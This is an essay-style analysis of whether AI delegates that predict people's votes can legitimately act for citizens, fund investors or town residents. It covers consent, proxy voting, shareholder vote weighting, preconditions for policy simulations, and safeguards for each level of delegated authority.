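Dworkin allowed that predicted consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, that helps justify treating him, even if the man later converts to a religion and condemns the doctor for it. The prediction is about what the man wanted at the time, in the circumstances he was in, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

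A delegate that predicts how the nurse would vote today is closer to the doctor than to the buyer of the painting. One that votes as she would after a year of study relies on consent she would give under different conditions, which is the kind Dworkin rejected. This is another reason not to let a delegate act as an imagined, better-informed version of its principal would.

The transfusion example still doesn't justify much voting on other people's behalf, because the doctor could not ask the patient, whereas the council can write to the nurse and wait a week. If she is in a coma, the town can decide about parking without her vote. A transfusion also mainly affects the patient, while the nurse's vote helps to impose a rule on the shopkeeper, who may reasonably want to know whether she cast it herself.

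If the nurse has actually told her delegate to vote on street closures for the next six months, the delegate has a real agreement to rely on, even if she later regrets one of its votes. Dworkin notes that a person who makes a bad bargain has still made it. But her permission is weaker if nobody told her how often delegates like hers are wrong.

### Would a perfect prediction be enough?

Concerns about accuracy can obscure whether a delegate has the right to decide for people, so it helps to imagine a delegate that never makes a mistake. Suppose a forecaster knows on the eve of an election exactly how each person will vote. Could the government legitimately cancel the election and install the predicted winner?

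One practical objection is that people trust the forecaster because earlier elections confirmed the forecasts, but after several cancelled elections nobody could tell whether the forecasts were still right. Whoever controlled them could then change the figures without anyone noticing.

Even if everyone knew the forecast was correct, replacing the vote with it might still stop people from trying to change the result, as they can before an election. If the nurse hears that the closure will fail by three votes, she can talk to four neighbours before polling day. The forecaster could include the effects of those conversations, but only if they are still going to happen, and she has no reason to have them if the vote is cancelled.

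The voters also lose control over the outcome, because it depends on someone's report of what they would have done in the cancelled election rather than on what they do. In a real election, they can surprise everyone, including themselves. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) describes democratic action as "authored action", which a person takes from within a role such as judge, teacher or citizen. Even if the forecast of a person's vote is correct, that person has not acted.

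Their standard may be too demanding for ordinary voting. Some people vote out of habit or spite, without thinking about their role as citizens, and their votes still count in full. But they did cast a vote, and that simpler requirement is enough to distinguish an election from a forecast.

The forecast in the example becomes much more acceptable if each voter gives the forecaster permission to submit a ballot, sees the ballot a week in advance, and can change or withdraw it until polling day. This resembles voting by proxy. The accuracy of the forecasts hasn't changed, so the improvement must come from the permission and the chance to intervene. People also give proxies to relatives who make mistakes, which suggests that a delegate with real permission doesn't have to be perfect.

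An exact forecast for an abstainer is that they won't vote, so to fill in a ballot for them, the delegate has to predict how they would vote if they did. In Madrid, where 8% of those eligible voted on the square, good predictions for the other 92% would have been useful. If those predictions had favored the opposite result, the city would have had a strong reason to extend the vote or knock on doors. But counting them as ballots would have overridden the choice of everyone who stayed away on purpose.

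### Deliberation that should change people

Democratic discussion can also change what people want. Lazar and Manuali object that delegates treat their principals' preferences as fixed at the first interview. Lazar and Manuali think repeated questioning could solve this, but they believe people lose something deeper when they no longer meet those they disagree with. Seeing a question from an opponent's point of view may make the result easier to live with, and they also value that experience in itself.

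The evidence from Anthis and colleagues only partly supports this. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average after direct discussion and by 13.9 after a delegate had spoken for them. The difference is statistically clear but small. Some of the movement in both cases may just be inconsistency, which the researchers couldn't rule out because they had no group that answered twice without either process in between. The people in direct discussion met only AI agents, so the researchers also couldn't measure the effect of facing another person.

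Defenders can reply that most people don't deliberate now. The nurse would be at work during the meeting with or without a delegate, and a delegate that sends her the cyclist's best argument gives her more contact with the other side than she has today. The reply is weaker for the shopkeeper, who does go to meetings and might stop. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* favours proxies but warns of this danger. It compares delegation to self-driving cars and argues that people should mind forgetting how to govern themselves even if they don't mind forgetting how to drive.

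Lazar and Manuali also doubt that delegates would preserve the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Delegates would lose much of this benefit if they shared one model's errors, though perfect copies of the voters would keep it.

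They also argue that political conflict brings out information that nobody would otherwise mention. At a meeting, the shopkeeper might reveal that the evening deliveries supply a pharmacy. The delegate wouldn't know this because no interviewer had asked about it. A town that uses delegates should therefore keep its public meetings and send what comes up there to every principal.

### One agent per citizen

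*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reflects their opinions, ethical intuitions and spending priorities. All the agents would vote on each proposed law, and each citizen would decide how much freedom to give their agent and when to step in. Lavi sees this as a return to direct democracy, which large societies gave up because nobody could follow every law.

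Lavi's proposal assumes that engineers have already solved the problems of bias, errors and safety. Voters could still be rash or misled, so she wants separate procedures for more fundamental decisions, much as constitutions protect certain principles from a passing majority. Citizens could also choose which sources their agents use, which would respect their judgement but might shelter them from unwelcome facts.

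Her answer on privacy is less convincing. She notes that armies and banks protect their digital systems, and that many people now post their political views online. She adds that the need for secrecy may disappear once power is widely shared. But the secret ballot also protects people from employers, landlords and relatives, and someone who posts some opinions has not agreed to reveal how they would vote on everything.

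Lavi thinks the most serious problem is that a strong central organiser must set up the system and then give up power. She responds with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that nobody can ever use the model unless someone develops it, and that developing it offers at least a small chance of a great improvement. The wager leaves out the possibility that someone builds the system and keeps control of it. A government or company that ran every citizen's agent could change the law by changing the agents, and the result would still look like direct democracy.

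She points to open-source models as a way to avoid depending on large technology companies. They help because a town can keep a fixed version, let outsiders inspect it, and run it on its own machines. But someone still trains the model, and the town inherits its default position. Someone in the town also has to write the prompts and approve the updates. Weinberg (2026) says in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. A council with one computer technician can't audit ten thousand delegates, even if the model is open-source.

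The supplier of a delegate could cast a person's vote, which is more power than a social media company has when it influences how someone votes. Defenders can fairly say that this dependence would not be entirely new, because companies already have great influence over politics through social media.

### Delegates for shareholders

AI delegates would be easier to test in investment funds. Millions of people own shares through funds, and the fund managers usually vote those shares for them. Some large managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors opted in to a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes giving each investor a delegate that learns their views and votes on every proposal.

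Each investor's weight v depends on the amount s they have invested, and the delegate estimates the probability p that the investor would support the proposal:

vᵢ = sᵢ / (total of all investments)

support = Σ vᵢ · pᵢ

Suppose three investors hold $55,000, $25,000 and $20,000, and their probabilities of support are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. Weighting each probability by the investor's share of the money gives 0.22 + 0.225 + 0.16, or 60.5% support. If each delegate rounds its estimate to a yes or no, only the two smaller investors count as supporters, and support falls to 45%. The fund can also choose between splitting its votes in proportion and casting them all with the majority. Investors should know these rules before they sign up, because the rules can determine the result.

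The proposal states that representation requires people to be able to authorise and control their representative. Investors would receive a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and could correct their delegate. The proposal's stated limitations include unclear law on who is responsible if a delegate misrepresents an investor, and the risk that similar delegates will all move in the same direction, as automated traders did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010.

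This case is easier than a parliament for several reasons. Investors already let someone else vote for them, usually someone who knows nothing about their views. They can sell their shares if they dislike the result. Influence depends on money, so nobody expects equal votes. Even a mediocre delegate could give small investors more influence than they have now.

The 2% figure supports the proposal by showing that offering people a choice is not enough to get them to take part, at least when they have to pick from a menu. It also weakens the proposal, because most of those investors might not authorise a delegate either. The fund could then enrol them automatically, but their delegates would have no more authorisation from them than the manager has. The pilot didn't offer delegates, so it can't show how many people would want one.

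The main alternative is an investor assembly, in which about 150 randomly chosen investors discuss the ethical questions and write guidelines for the manager. Its members would hear evidence and change their minds, but millions of other investors would not take part directly. The proposal suggests that delegates could complement an assembly. For instance, the assembly could set the guidelines, and the delegates could report where individual investors disagree with those guidelines.

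### Preconditions for using simulations in policy

A simulation can influence a decision even if it has no vote. For example, a council that reads "61% of residents would support this" in a simulation's results may stop asking residents. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado), a workshop paper from April 2026, proposes three conditions that should apply before a simulation informs an important decision.

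Luo and colleagues warn that simulating marginalised groups can turn past discrimination into what looks like a neutral technical finding. Once the finding is in an official record, later models may use it as a baseline. Luo and colleagues would accept such a simulation in a significant role only if its makers have checked it against what the community reports, collected the data with the community's participation, and stated what the model can't capture. Otherwise, the makers should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently in the record.

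The second condition is participation, and asking for comments at the end is not enough. The people the simulation represents should help choose the scenarios, assumptions and outcomes to measure. They should then help check the results, receive them in plain language, and have a formal chance to dispute them before anyone makes a recommendation. In the high-street case, night workers might point out that the simulation measures shop sales and traffic but not whether people can get home.

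Third, the simulation should be accountable. The official record should name who commissioned it, who chose the scenarios and who checked it. The body that pays for the simulation should not control the checking, and people the decision affects should have a defined way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulation, and to update the reports as others use the simulation.

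Meeting these conditions takes time, which simulations are supposed to save. But a few dozen residents could do most of the design work, so the town would not have to recruit everyone. Opinions are also easier to check than behaviour. The council can ask residents what they think of a road closure that never happened, but nobody can observe how traffic would have flowed under it.

Accurate delegates can also be used against the people they represent. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulation of immigrants that could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport people. A council could similarly use its delegates to find the street whose residents would object least to a waste depot. The residents' permission should therefore specify the purpose, and the town should refuse other uses even when the delegates would be accurate.

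### Four uses and what each needs

The right safeguards depend on how much the delegates' result decides. Each use in the table also needs the safeguards in the rows above it.

| Use | What the result does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Helps the council find problems in a plan | Permission to use people's data, known cases to check against, and a clear label |
| Advice | Informs councillors, who decide | A recent test on residents' own answers, independent checking, and a chance to dispute the result |
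| Default vote with override | Counts unless the principal changes it | Each person's permission, notice before the vote, and a real vote if unconfirmed votes would decide |
| Binding vote | Takes effect with no further human decision | Legal authority from a vote by people, narrow and reversible decisions, and a way to end the arrangement |

Rehearsal is the easiest use to justify because the simulation only has to raise useful questions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation of 13,000 agents that helped shape emergency training and evacuation plans but did not serve as a forecast. It recommends starting with scenarios that people can verify. The town could rehearse the closure this way and might discover that nobody has planned for the pharmacy's deliveries. Councillors could check this themselves, whether or not any delegate was faithful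 to its principal.

An error is more likely to affect the decision when the delegates' prediction is used as advice. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) recommends using simulations in early planning, to support decision-makers and never to replace them. That is hard to ensure, because decision-makers can give a precise percentage more weight than it deserves. The council should publish the prediction next to a poll of real residents and give reasons for its decision other than the delegates' preference. If councillors always follow the delegates, the advice is in practice a binding vote.

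A default vote with override is the first use in which delegates exercise their principals' power. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that a proxy could vote without asking when its principal's past behaviour makes the answer clear, and ask when it doesn't. Principals could decide how often they want to be consulted. This is sensible for someone who has chosen it, but not overriding a vote is weak evidence of consenting to it. Few users of HABERMOLT ever revised an opinion, and Rymon describes a general tendency to approve what automated systems produce without scrutiny.

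If delegates misjudge 20% of 10,000 residents, they cast 2,000 wrong votes. If 9% of the residents check their delegates and correct every mistake they find, they fix about 180 of those votes and leave about 1,820 wrong. The town should therefore count confirmed and unconfirmed votes separately. Suppose 45 residents have confirmed their votes and oppose the closure by 24 to 21, while 55 unconfirmed votes favour it by 31 to 24. The closure then wins by 52 to 48 only because of people who may never have checked their votes, so the council should ask them directly before it acts.

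A simulated parliament in the strict sense would have no human members and would cast binding votes. It could have some claim to authority if residents themselves had voted to set it up in a referendum, could vote again at fixed intervals on whether to keep it, and could take a decision away from it at any time. People would have to keep the power to change its rules, since otherwise the delegates could extend their own authority. A named official would also need the power to stop it and the duty to answer for it.

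Even then, a simulated parliament should handle only a narrow range of questions. Rymon's review finds that automated decisions work best when the aims are clear and stable and similar cases recur, which excludes most of what a parliament debates. Lazar and Manuali argue that equality and authorisation matter more when a decision uses the coercive power of the state. A gardening club could let its members' delegates set the watering rota, because anyone who dislikes the result can complain, swap a shift or leave. A shopkeeper who dislikes a decision about the high street can't leave without giving up the shop.
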